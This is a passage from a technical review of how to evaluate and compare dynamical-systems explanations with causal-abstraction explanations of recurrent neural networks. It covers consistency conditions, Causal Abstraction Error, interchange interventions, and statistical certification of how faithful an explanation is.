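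If h* is a fixed point of the network, so that F(h*, x) = h*, then G(τ(h*), x) = τ(h*), which makes τ(h*) a fixed point of the explanation G. But a fixed point of G need not correspond to a fixed point of the network. For example, the network from the first section, whose memory decays by 1% per step, has only one fixed point in silence, at zero. With the sign of h as τ, the graph is exact in silence but has two fixed points.

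### Linear maps and linear rules

Suppose that the explanation is linear, with v = Ph and G(v, x) = Av + Cx, and that near a fixed point the network follows Jh + Bx, with h measured from the fixed point. The consistency condition becomes

PJh + PBx = APh + Cx

for all h and x, which requires PJ = AP and PB = C. The equation PJ = AP limits what the explanation may leave out. If P maps a displacement d to zero, then PJd = APd = 0, so whatever the map discards must stay discarded at the next step. (In an ideal latent circuit, by contrast, activity that starts in the subspace stays in it.)

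A two-unit network shows why this matters:

h₁(t+1) = 0.9h₁(t) + 0.5h₂(t)
h₂(t+1) = 0.5h₂(t)

A displacement of the first unit alone lasts longest, shrinking by only 10% per step, so v = h₁ seems the natural choice. It fails, because h₂ feeds into h₁, and two states with the same h₁ can have different values of h₁ one step later. The map v = h₁ + 1.25h₂ works:

v(t+1) = 0.9h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 0.625h₂ = 0.9v(t)

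The weights 1 and 1.25 form the left eigenvector of J for the eigenvalue 0.9. Activity persists only along the first unit's direction, but calculating how much will persist requires the activity of both units.

With a single variable, P is a left eigenvector ℓ and the explanation is

v(t+1) = λv(t) + ℓᵀBx(t)

For the sentiment LSTM, λ is about 0.999 for the slowest direction, and ℓᵀBx is the score that Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed for each word. The equation therefore describes a running total to which each word adds its score. It is both a causal graph with one variable and the linearized dynamics along the line attractor, so the two explanations of this network are the same to first order.

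Some networks meet the condition exactly without any linearization. In the rank-one networks that Dinc and colleagues studied, the units influence one another only through κ, a weighted average of their activity. Averaging the update of all the units with the same weights gives

κ(t+1) = (1 − α)κ(t) + (α/N) Σ n_i tanh(m_i κ(t) + input)

The right-hand side depends on h only through κ, so the linear map τ(h) = κ is consistent for every hidden state, even though the rule is nonlinear. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) prove a more general result for acyclic causal models in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*. If the low-level variables influence one another only through a few latent factors, and background noise doesn't act on the factors directly, the model over the factors is a causal abstraction of the full model.

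### Discrete graphs

If the explanation is a graph whose variables take finitely many values, τ divides the hidden states into regions, one for each combination of values. The condition requires that, for each permitted input, F send every region entirely into a single region. G is the table of these mappings.

In the one-unit flip-flop h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + 3x(t)), the regions are the positive and the negative states. Silence and full pulses meet the condition, but a pulse of +0.5 does not. It makes negative states above −0.75 positive and leaves those below −0.75 negative, so no table can be right for every negative state.

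An interchange intervention fits the same scheme. The swap produces a new hidden state, which the map must translate into the base's values with only the swapped variable changed. If the new state is permitted, the consistency condition then covers everything after the swap.

### From exact to approximate

For trained networks, which rarely meet the condition exactly, a graded version is

error = average of D( G(τ(h), x), τ(F(h, x)) )

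where D is a distance between two settings of the explanation's variables and the average runs over a distribution of hidden states and inputs. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed an early version in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019). They call a high-level model an approximate abstraction if its distance from the translated low-level model is below a chosen threshold, and they prove that the distance is zero only when the abstraction is exact. As Geiger and colleagues point out, one of their versions uses the largest distance over all interventions instead of an average.

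An arithmetic example from Geiger and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. The low-level model adds two whole numbers, and the high-level model uses only multiples of 10. The alignment map rounds down, so 17 + 25 = 42 translates to 40, but the high-level model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. It is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits. For the same two models and the same map, the average error is therefore 4.5, the largest error is 10, and the average is 0.45 if D only records whether the answers match.

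### Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, developed this idea into the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). Let μ be a change to the low-level system and ν the corresponding change to the explanation. After each change, CAE compares the explanation's variables with the translated variables of the system. It comes in two versions, which differ in how they choose the changes:

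CAE↓ = average over ν, and over μ that translate to ν, of D( explanation after ν, τ(system after μ) )

CAE↑ = average over μ of D( explanation after τ(μ), τ(system after μ) )

The top-down version, CAE↓, draws a value for the explanation, then picks a matching low-level state. For the flip-flop, it might draw M = +1, then pick h = 0.2 from the positive states. The bottom-up version, CAE↑, draws h = 0.2 and translates it to M = +1. An explanation with zero error in one version has zero error in the other, but errors above zero can differ because the two versions sample different states. Both versions randomly choose how many variables to change, which ones, and their new values, so many tests change several variables at once.

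CAE also tests the system variables that the alignment map leaves out. Leaving a variable out amounts to claiming that it has no effect on the explanation's variables, and Méloux and colleagues argue that this claim needs its own test. In some samples, they replace the unmapped variables with random noise and leave the explanation unchanged. Any resulting change in the translated result counts as error.

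In the two-unit network above, the map v = h₁ leaves out h₂. Noise of size 1 in h₂ shifts v by 0.5 at the next step, although the explanation predicts no shift. If h₂ is always zero in ordinary runs, trajectory scores and swaps would not reveal this, just as they would not distinguish the twin flip-flop networks described earlier. The map v = h₁ + 1.25h₂ leaves out the direction (1.25, −1) rather than a unit. Noise along that direction does not affect v at any later step, so this map passes the noise test. CAE assigns each low-level variable to one variable of the explanation or to none, so a researcher would have to change coordinates before testing such a direction.

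The older scores fit the same formula with different choices:

| Score | Translation | Sampled states | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step error | None | States from ordinary runs | Length of the difference |
| 1 − IIA | Alignment map | States assembled from two runs | 0 if the outputs match, 1 if not |
| CAE | Alignment map | Random values, including noise in unmapped parts | The researcher's choice |

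Méloux and colleagues also prove that errors add up at most linearly along a chain of explanations. This suggests a way to join the two traditions. The error of a linearized model against the network, plus the error of a causal graph against the linearized model, would give an upper limit on the graph's error against the network. However, the proof requires matching intervention distributions at all levels and uses a distance between probability distributions. For deterministic models, this distance is 0 if two predictions are identical and 1 if they differ at all. A linearized model is almost never exactly right, so its error would be close to 1 and the limit would be useless. The result is more likely to be useful for a chain of discrete graphs.

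### A benchmark with known answers

Méloux and colleagues tested which scores can distinguish good explanations from bad ones, using ten simulated systems that already have an accepted high-level explanation. The systems include a gas of 128 particles, explained by the gas laws; a simulation of individual predators and prey, explained by two population equations; diffusing particles, a magnet, a gene network and two electronic circuits; and the 6502 microprocessor, described at three levels of detail. The researchers wrote the alignment map for each system by hand, then made invalid versions by changing the explanation, the map or the operating conditions. For example, they reversed a rule in the gene network's explanation and compressed the gas until the ideal gas law no longer held.

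They tested more than thirty scores. Some compare outputs or their distributions, some measure sensitivity to inputs, and others measure how much information the system's state carries about the explanation's variables. The causal group includes IIA and CAE. Three of the scores for dynamical systems are close relatives of the trajectory scores discussed earlier:

- Trajectory error is the rollout error, squared and averaged over the run.
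- Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses time locally to find the best match between two runs, and so forgives errors of timing.
- The SINDy residual takes its name from a method for discovering equations from data. It starts the explanation from the system's true current state, predicts the next change, and divides the error by the size of the true changes. Apart from a final rescaling, its square is one minus the skill score defined earlier.

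Scores in the causal abstraction group separated valid from invalid explanations best and applied to the most systems. To count successes, Méloux and colleagues required a normalized error of at most 0.10 for a valid explanation and at least 0.15 for an invalid one. They chose these thresholds after seeing the scores on the same benchmark, so the classification would probably be somewhat less clean on new systems.

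In the benchmark, Méloux and colleagues implemented trajectory scores only for the predator-prey system. That is enough to show that such scores don't apply to static circuits, but not to rank them against IIA or CAE on recurrent networks.

### Six controlled failures

The study's six small experiments are its more informative part. Each compares a valid explanation with an invalid one that either agrees with it on all ordinary data or differs from it only under particular interventions. Méloux and colleagues computed each score in 100 runs and checked whether it differed significantly between the two explanations.

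| Experiment | What is wrong in the invalid case | IIA | CAE without noise in unmapped variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden confounder | An omitted resource affects the final number of prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| 2. Backup path | Two omitted variables can switch the output on | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| 3. Wrong intermediate variable | Two errors in the explanation cancel out | Missed | Detected | Detected |
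| 4. Spurious mediator | The explanation adds an effect of m on the output | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| 5. Unreachable states | The explanation is wrong only for a value that never occurs | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| 6. Wrong causal direction | The explanation leaves out the effect of m on the output | Missed | Detected | Detected |

In experiment 2, the explanation is a chain in which X sets M and M sets the output. The system also has two variables, a and b, that the explanation leaves out. In the valid case they do nothing. In the invalid case the output is on if m is on or if a and b differ. In ordinary runs a and b never differ, so this extra path has no effect. Swapping m between runs doesn't activate the path either, so IIA misses the fault, but random noise in a and b does activate it.

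Experiment 3 involves no omitted variable. The system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The false explanation has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3, so it also gives z = 2x + 3. Replacing m with its value from another run changes z to that run's value in both the system and the explanation. IIA compares only outputs, so it does not detect the error. CAE also compares m, which is 2 in the system and 3 in the explanation when x = 1.

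But the false explanation in experiment 3 is wrong only because the alignment map is fixed. If the map multiplies the system's m by 1.5, both of the explanation's equations hold exactly for every input and every intervention on m. The two explanations then differ only in their units for m. An analyst of a trained network usually has to learn the map, and a search that allows rescaling would correctly accept the explanation. The experiment is a fair test for systems where the meaning of m is settled in advance, such as the voltage on a wire.

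The equations alone suggest that IIA should detect the errors in experiments 4 and 6, but it detected those in 4 and 5. In experiment 6, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the false explanation computes y = 3x + 2 directly from x. With x = 0 as the base and x = 1 as the source, copying m changes the system's output from 2 to 5, but the explanation still predicts 2. An ordinary swap should therefore expose the error. In experiment 5, m can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 but is always 0 or 2 in ordinary runs, and the false explanation is wrong only when m is 1. Swaps between ordinary runs never produce that value, so they should miss the error. The noise that Méloux and colleagues added to the variables, or the way they implemented the swaps, may account for the difference. The first three experiments are better evidence of what IIA misses, because those misses follow from the equations.

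### How many interventions it takes

In most systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough for the CAE scores to separate valid from invalid explanations almost every time. The gas needed more because its measurements were noisier. For the noisy gene network, CAE↓ needed 25 to 30 interventions and CAE↑ needed more.

These figures come from comparing the scores of an explanation known to be valid with those of one known to be invalid. A researcher with one explanation of unknown quality has neither for comparison and must decide how much error is acceptable.

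The number of interventions needed also depends on how rarely the explanation fails. Méloux and colleagues tested this on transformers that rank the numbers in a list. The false explanation gave the wrong rank to the first number, but only when that number was the smallest. This happens with probability 1/ℓ for a list of length ℓ, and detecting the error 95% of the time took about 2.5ℓ interventions. At that rate, an error that affects one intervention in 1,000 would take about 2,500 interventions to detect. Thirty samples would therefore be far too few to test a flip-flop explanation that fails only in a narrow band of states near the boundary between two memories.

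CAE also worked as a graded score. Méloux and colleagues distorted the ideal gas law by raising temperature to a power other than 1. The error was near zero at the correct power of 1 and rose steadily on both sides, to about 0.7 at a power of 0.5 and 0.42 at 1.5. Comparing two good explanations was harder. In a thin gas, they compared the ideal gas law with the Van der Waals equation, which corrects for the size and attraction of the particles:

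| Quantities set and predicted | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals |
|---|---|---|
| Set volume and temperature, predict pressure | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Set pressure and temperature, predict volume | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| Set pressure and volume, predict temperature | 0.028 | 0.044 |

Méloux and colleagues describe the Van der Waals equation as slightly more faithful in most conditions, but here it has the lower error in only one of three rows. Each figure comes from ten samples, so the differences may be noise. At higher densities, where the corrections matter, the Van der Waals equation stayed accurate for longer, but eventually both equations failed.

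### What the benchmark leaves open

None of the ten systems is a trained recurrent network. The only neural network among them is a transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a known program, so its variables are stored in known locations. Trained networks spread variables over many units, and their true explanation is unknown. CAE's good results on the benchmark are a reason to try it on recurrent networks, but they don't show how it would perform there.

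Most of the systems also have no unmapped variables, so CAE's distinctive noise test cannot be applied to them. The paper names the logic circuit and the gene network as the two exceptions, but its description of the logic circuit says that it has no unmapped variables either, which would leave only the gene network. The evidence for the noise test therefore comes mainly from experiments 1 and 2, which Méloux and colleagues built to contain the kind of fault it detects. The same team designed the systems, the faults and the winning score, so a set of faults chosen by other researchers would be a stronger test. The team has released the code and invites others to contribute systems.

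In experiment 5, the noise also occasionally pushed the system into a state that never occurs naturally, which raised the error of the valid explanation and made the invalid one harder to detect. The hidden state of a recurrent network can move in many directions that it never takes during ordinary activity, so the result could easily depend on the amount of noise.

Finally, CAE takes the alignment map as given, so a contrived map can produce a low error. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the non-linear representation dilemma unsolved. They make such maps harder to construct, but not impossible, by requiring that no low-level variable belong to two high-level ones, applying the noise test and changing several variables at once.

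### When the explanation's interventions are ambiguous

An explanation can correctly summarize a correct causal model and still wrongly predict the effects of interventions on its own variables. Suppose two units, h₁ and h₂, are equal in every ordinary run, and the network outputs h₁. An explanation with the single variable v = h₁ + h₂ predicts an output of v/2, which is correct in all of those runs.

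Suppose an experimenter wants to raise v by 2. Raising both units by 1 raises the output by 1, as the explanation predicts. Raising only h₁ by 2 raises the output by 2, and raising only h₂ by 2 has no effect. F predicts all three results correctly, but the explanation cannot, because all three edits translate to the same change in v. The explanation is valid only if the permitted interventions always move both units together.

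The choice of inputs raises a related problem. Saulus and colleagues cite Beckers and Halpern's observation that two models can match under one distribution of background conditions even though their mechanisms differ. Under Beckers and Halpern's stricter definition, every distribution of the low-level conditions must have a corresponding distribution of the high-level conditions that produces a match.

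A researcher can legitimately restrict the permitted interventions, but only before seeing the results. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) illustrate this with a dialogue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar sets B to 5 and finds that A has changed too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and asks him to try again. When he gets B = 5 with A unchanged, she declares her prediction confirmed. But she would have rejected any intervention that changed A, so her prediction could not have failed, and the same result could have occurred if B caused A.

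Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under this circular reading, every causal model that fits the ordinary data also counts as correct about interventions, so no experiment can refute it. They also prove that any rule for matching actions to interventions becomes circular if it meets four requirements that each seem desirable. They discuss five rules that avoid this circularity, each of which fails at least one of the requirements.

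A researcher who edits a hidden state h, sees the prediction fail and then dismisses the edit as unnatural is reasoning like Sofia. The researcher may be right, since some edits produce states that the network never visits. But the criterion for an acceptable edit has to depend on h, not on whether the prediction succeeded. For example, the researcher could replace the component of h along a given direction, leave the rest alone, and accept the edited state only if it lies within a stated distance of states from ordinary runs. This is easy to check in a trained network because the experimenter knows exactly what changed.

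### One formula, several rankings

Two explanations scored with the same formula aren't necessarily on the same scale. CAE compares each explanation with the network in the explanation's own variables, so a less detailed explanation has fewer ways to be wrong. For example, an explanation whose only variable is always 0 meets the consistency condition perfectly, because every hidden state translates to 0 and stays there. Requiring every explanation to predict the network's output would exclude this one, but predicting one bit with a graph would still be easier than predicting the activity of 100 units with a linearized model.

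Even when both explanations predict the same quantity, the ranking can depend on the remaining choices. Take the constructed network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + x(t)) again, with its linearized model and its binary graph, and translate the graph's values into h = ±0.9575. Suppose that the test contains only two kinds of intervention:

- The experimenter sets h to 0.5 and gives no input. The network moves to 0.762, the linearized model predicts 0.881, and the graph predicts 0.9575.
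- The experimenter sets h to 0.9575 and gives a pulse of −4. The network moves to −0.970, the linearized model predicts 0.625, and the graph predicts −0.9575.

The linearized model is more accurate without a pulse, and the graph is much more accurate with one. If D is the squared difference, the linearized model has the lower average error only when pulses make up less than about 0.9% of the test. If D is the absolute difference, that threshold rises to about 4.6%. With 2% pulses, the graph therefore has the lower average squared error and the linearized model has the lower average absolute error, although the network, explanations and interventions are the same. If D records only whether the sign is right, the graph does at least as well as the linearized model at any pulse frequency. If the score is the largest error instead of the average, the graph does better whenever the test allows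 pulses, however rare they are in ordinary runs.

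## How can the two be compared fairly on one network?

There seems to be no established protocol for comparing a dynamical explanation with a causal graph of the same recurrent network. The procedure proposed below combines published methods, mostly developed for other systems, with inferences from the disagreements described so far. A researcher should settle the distance measure, the mix of interventions and similar details before seeing any results, because these choices can change which explanation scores higher.

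| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Fix the behaviour and the time horizon | Inference from scores that change with the horizon |
| Make both explanations predict the same quantity | Published for causal models; the extension to linearized models is inference |
| Test both on one held-out set of interventions, grouped by size and by whether the resulting states occur naturally | Paired testing and checks for unnatural states are published; the grouping is inference |
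| Give both the same fitting data and comparable freedom in the alignment map | Inference from published failures of flexible maps |
| Include a "no change" forecast, a random alignment and a noisy rerun of the network | Similar controls are published separately; the combination is inference |
| Report a table of scores | Inference, supported by published misrankings of circuits |

### Shared predictions and interventions

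For the three-line flip-flop, the researcher could use both explanations to predict the three outputs 1, 10 and 50 steps after an intervention. The graph predicts these directly, while the linearized model predicts a hidden state that the network's own readout must convert into outputs. To compare hidden states as well, the researcher has to convert the graph's values back into h, for example by using the average hidden state for each combination of memories in the fitting data. The horizon should be long enough for new pulses to arrive, because two states that give the same output can give different outputs after the next pulse.

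The comparison then tests both explanations on the same interventions, drawn from runs that neither used for fitting. Some interventions will produce states that the network never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. If the natural states fill a disc of radius r, combining one coordinate from each of two states on its edge can give a point outside the disc, √2 r from the centre. For three common intervention methods, the paper also found a larger difference between edited and natural states than between two samples of natural states.

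The difference between edited and natural states is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. But in one example constructed by Grant and colleagues, an edit produces the expected answer only by activating a unit that is inactive in every natural state. In another, an edit works in some contexts and gives the wrong answer in others. They recommend reporting how far the edited states diverge from natural ones and testing the edits in different contexts. In a recurrent network, the context includes the inputs that arrive after the edit.

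Excluding every unnatural state would remove useful tests, such as the one that distinguished the twin flip-flops. The researcher can instead score natural and unnatural cases separately. To tell them apart, the researcher can measure how far each edited state is from the nearest state in ordinary runs and compare this with the usual distance between states from separate runs. Small and large displacements also need separate scores, because a linearized model is much more likely to fail on large ones.

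### Comparable freedom and controls

Giving both explanations comparable freedom is harder. The graph needs a fitted alignment map, while the linearized model can use h as it is but contains far more numbers. In a 100-unit network with 26 fixed points, the recurrent Jacobians have 260,000 entries, whereas one direction for a memory variable has only 99 free parameters. However, F determines the Jacobians, so the researcher can't adjust their entries to improve the score, but can adjust the cutoff for slow points, the number of fixed points and the variable to linearize.

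A reasonable standard is to give both explanations the same fitting data and the same number of attempts, and to choose the class of alignment maps in advance. Even then, a high score isn't conclusive, because parasite features like those Sutter and colleagues found can score highly with linear maps.

The researcher should also repeat the fitting over several runs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes in the data or settings of automated circuit searches gave very different circuits, and they recommend routinely reporting stability. In a recurrent network, refitting could change the alignment map, the list of fixed points or both.

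The "no change" forecast shows how much of a score comes from the state's persistence. For the random alignment, the researcher keeps the graph but assigns its variables to random directions of h. For a similar control on the dynamical explanation, the researcher linearizes the network around random states from ordinary runs, including its movement at those states. If this scores as well as linearizing around the fixed points, the score supports a local linear approximation but not the fixed points themselves. Rerunning the network with noise of the size it encountered in training gives a realistic upper limit on the score. In a chaotic network, scoring should also stop when the rerun diverges from the original.

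The constructed network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + x(t)) shows why comparing the two explanations takes more than one score. The table gives the absolute error in h after one step and whether the predicted memory is correct after ten steps. The causal graph's values stand for h = ±0.9575.

| Intervention | Linearized at all three fixed points | Graph | "No change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set h to 0.9, no input | 0.001, correct | 0.011, correct | 0.047, correct |
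| Set h to 0.3, no input | 0.063, correct | 0.420, correct | 0.237, correct |
| Leave h at 0.9575, pulse of −4 | 1.594, wrong | 0.012, correct | 1.927, wrong |

In the second row, the graph predicts the next state less accurately than a "no change" baseline but gets the memory right, and a single average would hide this difference.

Faithfulness scores can give the wrong ranking even when the explanations are all of one kind. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size, made by replacing some components of a reference circuit with others. The circuit with the better faithfulness score sometimes did worse on held-out behaviour, even though both tests used the same kind of intervention.

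### Coverage and accuracy

Restricting an explanation to fewer cases can make it more accurate. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, measured this trade-off in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They fine-tuned it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and proposed several graphs, each with one intermediate variable that held one of the numbers, the sum of two, or the sum of all three. The graph with the full sum is trivial because it doesn't specify how the network reaches the answer.

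They used DAS and found separate subspaces for the three numbers in the first four layers. By layer 11, only the full sum remained. In the layers between, every graph except the trivial one was only partly accurate. An accuracy of 70% is hard to interpret, because the graph could be mostly right or completely misleading.

Pîslar and colleagues therefore let different graphs explain different inputs. They tested swaps between all pairs of the 1,000 possible inputs. A greedy search then assigned as many inputs as it could to each graph while keeping the IIA within each group above a threshold. The remaining inputs went to the trivial graph. The strength of the combined explanation is

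strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial graph) / (all inputs)

In layer 7, combinations of graphs were stronger than single graphs at accuracy thresholds from 90% to 100%. A second task used 64 logical expressions, such as "not (X and not Y)". In layer 10, single graphs covered at most about half of these inputs with 100% accuracy, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

At a threshold of 80%, every graph covered all 64 inputs, so that threshold is too lenient to distinguish the graphs. For a graph whose variable is X, a swap with no effect would give the predicted answer about 75% of the time, because X differs in only half of the pairs and changing it affects the answer in only half of those.

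The accuracy also counts only swaps between inputs assigned to the same graph, so covering 75% of the inputs means covering at most 56% of the possible swaps. Because the search groups inputs by their test results, it produces a list of inputs instead of a rule for assigning new ones to graphs. A list is enough for 64 inputs, but a recurrent network's hidden states are continuous, so the researcher would need a rule based on h and x, chosen on the fitting data and tested on new interventions.

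For a linearized model, the equivalent of the trivial graph is F itself. The linearized model's strength is then the share of cases in which the researcher doesn't have to run the network. Suppose the researcher sets h to a random value between −1 and 1 in the constructed network, gives no input, and accepts a one-step error of up to 0.05. A model linearized at the two stable points is accurate enough when |h| is above 0.635, which is 36% of cases. Adding the unstable point covers the states within 0.276 of 0 and raises the total to 64%. With all three points, coverage is 36% for a tolerance of 0.01 and 82% for 0.1.

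The binary graph covers only 24% of the same cases at a tolerance of 0.05, but it also covers pulses of +4 and −4 from any state. An explanation that used the graph for strong pulses and the linearized model near its fixed points would cover more than either alone. The linearized model's coverage, like its accuracy, depends on the distribution of states. In ordinary runs with only strong pulses and silence, it meets the tolerance on every silent step.

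### How many interventions are enough?

If an explanation is wrong on a fraction p of interventions, n independent tests all miss the error with probability (1 − p)^n. Reducing this probability to 5% takes about 3/p tests. For an error rate of 2%, it takes 149 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Méloux and colleagues found that the number of tests also grew in proportion to 1/p in the transformers they tested.

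Grouping the interventions can reduce the number of tests needed to catch an error. If the overall error rate is 2% and all the failures occur among the 10% of interventions that put the state near a boundary, the error rate in that group is 20%, and 14 tests there give at least a 95% chance of catching one. Measuring the error rate takes more tests than catching an error. Three failures in 149 tests give an estimated rate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.8%.

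These figures assume independent tests. Twenty swaps in one run share the same inputs and may all fail together, so it is safer to use one intervention per run or to treat each run's average score as a single observation.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides confidence bounds for such tests. The method, CIF, certifies the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. IIA fits this description directly, while a trajectory error needs a cap. If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of

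observed average ± √(ln(40) / 2n)

This interval isn't valid if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good, because each look is another chance to be misled. CIF instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with at least 95% probability, all contain the true average. The simplest version is valid but gives wide intervals. It divides the permitted 5% risk among all possible looks, giving look n a share proportional to 1/n².

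A narrower version uses betting. Suppose that an explanation has a true error rate of 2% and the researcher wants to show that the rate is below 5%. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money, multiplies it by 1.025 after each correct prediction and by 0.525 after each error. If the error rate were exactly 5%, the average multiplier would be

0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1

and it would be lower for any higher rate. The chance of ever reaching 20 units would then be at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the researcher looked. Reaching 20 units is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 5%. With a true rate of 2%, the money typically grows by about 1.1% per test and reaches 20 after about 265 tests. Asiaee's version also adjusts the size of the bet to earlier results.

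| Goal, if 2% of tests fail throughout | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| See at least one error, with 95% probability | 149 |
| Show a rate below 5%, Hoeffding, number fixed in advance | about 2,050 |
| Show a rate below 5%, Hoeffding, repeated looks | about 12,800 |
| Show a rate below 5%, fixed bet, repeated looks | about 265 |

If the researcher tries 20 alignment maps on the same interventions and reports the best, a simple correction divides the 5% risk by 20. The gambler then needs 400 units, which takes about 530 tests. Choosing the map on separate data makes this correction unnecessary.

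CIF also lets the researcher search for failures during testing. Each intervention comes from the stated distribution with probability 1 − α and otherwise from a search for likely failures. CIF then weights each result by the intervention's probability under the stated distribution divided by its probability under this mixture. In the example with failures near a boundary, suppose α is 0.3 and the search always picks boundary cases. These make up 37% of the tests instead of 10%, and the unweighted error rate rises to 7.4%. Weighting each boundary case by 10/37 brings the estimate back to 2%. The weights never exceed 1/(1 − α), so a few results can't dominate the estimate.

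In one experiment, Asiaee reduced a layer of a digit classifier from 512 units to as few as 32 and swapped each remaining unit's value between two images with a set probability. At a 10% swap probability, the best 256-unit version agreed with the original network in 99.0% of tests. The betting method needed 64 tests to certify agreement of at least 90%, while the Hoeffding method needed 1,141. At a 50% swap probability, the same version agreed in 69% of tests, and no reduced version could be certified at 90%.

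In a second experiment, circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small recovered 96–97% of the behaviour under study. Certifying that recovery was at least 95% took 840 tests for the smallest circuit and 357 for the largest.

Testing two explanations on the same interventions also helps, because the difference between their scores often varies less than the scores do. Two of the reduced classifiers differed by 3.3 percentage points, which is less than the Hoeffding margin of 6.7 points but more than the betting margin of 1.6 points, so only the betting method could establish which was better.

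To check the bounds, Asiaee repeated an evaluation 500 times, checking the interval after every 10 tests and stopping once it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time. The benefits of searching for failures were less clear. Asiaee considers the search more useful for finding failures than for certifying good explanations, but ordinary sampling typically needed fewer tests for both. Its median was 88 tests against the search's 118 for exposing a poor explanation, and 1,217 against 3,800 for certifying a good one. The poor explanation was wrong almost half the time, so this comparison doesn't show how well the search would find failures in an explanation that is wrong 2% of the time.

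A narrow interval also doesn't show that the score measures the right thing. One reduction method agreed with the classifier only about 10% of the time, the chance rate for ten digits, even when it kept 384 of the 512 units. Removing units at random left 98.8% agreement. This suggests a problem with the method or its implementation, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't identify it.

### When one ranking is not enough

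One explanation can be ranked above the other if it does better in every group of interventions and on every shared prediction, but often neither does. Working out how much noise a memory can tolerate requires the distance to the boundary and the rate of recovery, which the binary graph leaves out. A list of fixed points doesn't include the effects of swaps, which are needed to tell whether a network stores three memories separately. Combining the two scores would require deciding how much each question matters, which experiments on the network can't determine.

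Both explanations should be tested on the same predictions. Otherwise, each side could excuse any failure by claiming that its explanation answers a different question, and choose the score on which it does best. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports this requirement by arguing that a system implements a computation only if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system. If so, a causal graph that is meant to describe what the network computes has to predict the effects of interventions. A dynamical explanation has to do the same if it claims that the flow between states produces the behaviour.

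For the flip-flop, both explanations can be used to predict whether a given push will switch the memory, so both should be tested on that. The time the switch takes can remain a separate test of the dynamical explanation. A missing prediction for a weak pulse should lower the graph's coverage score, and a wrong one should lower its accuracy score.
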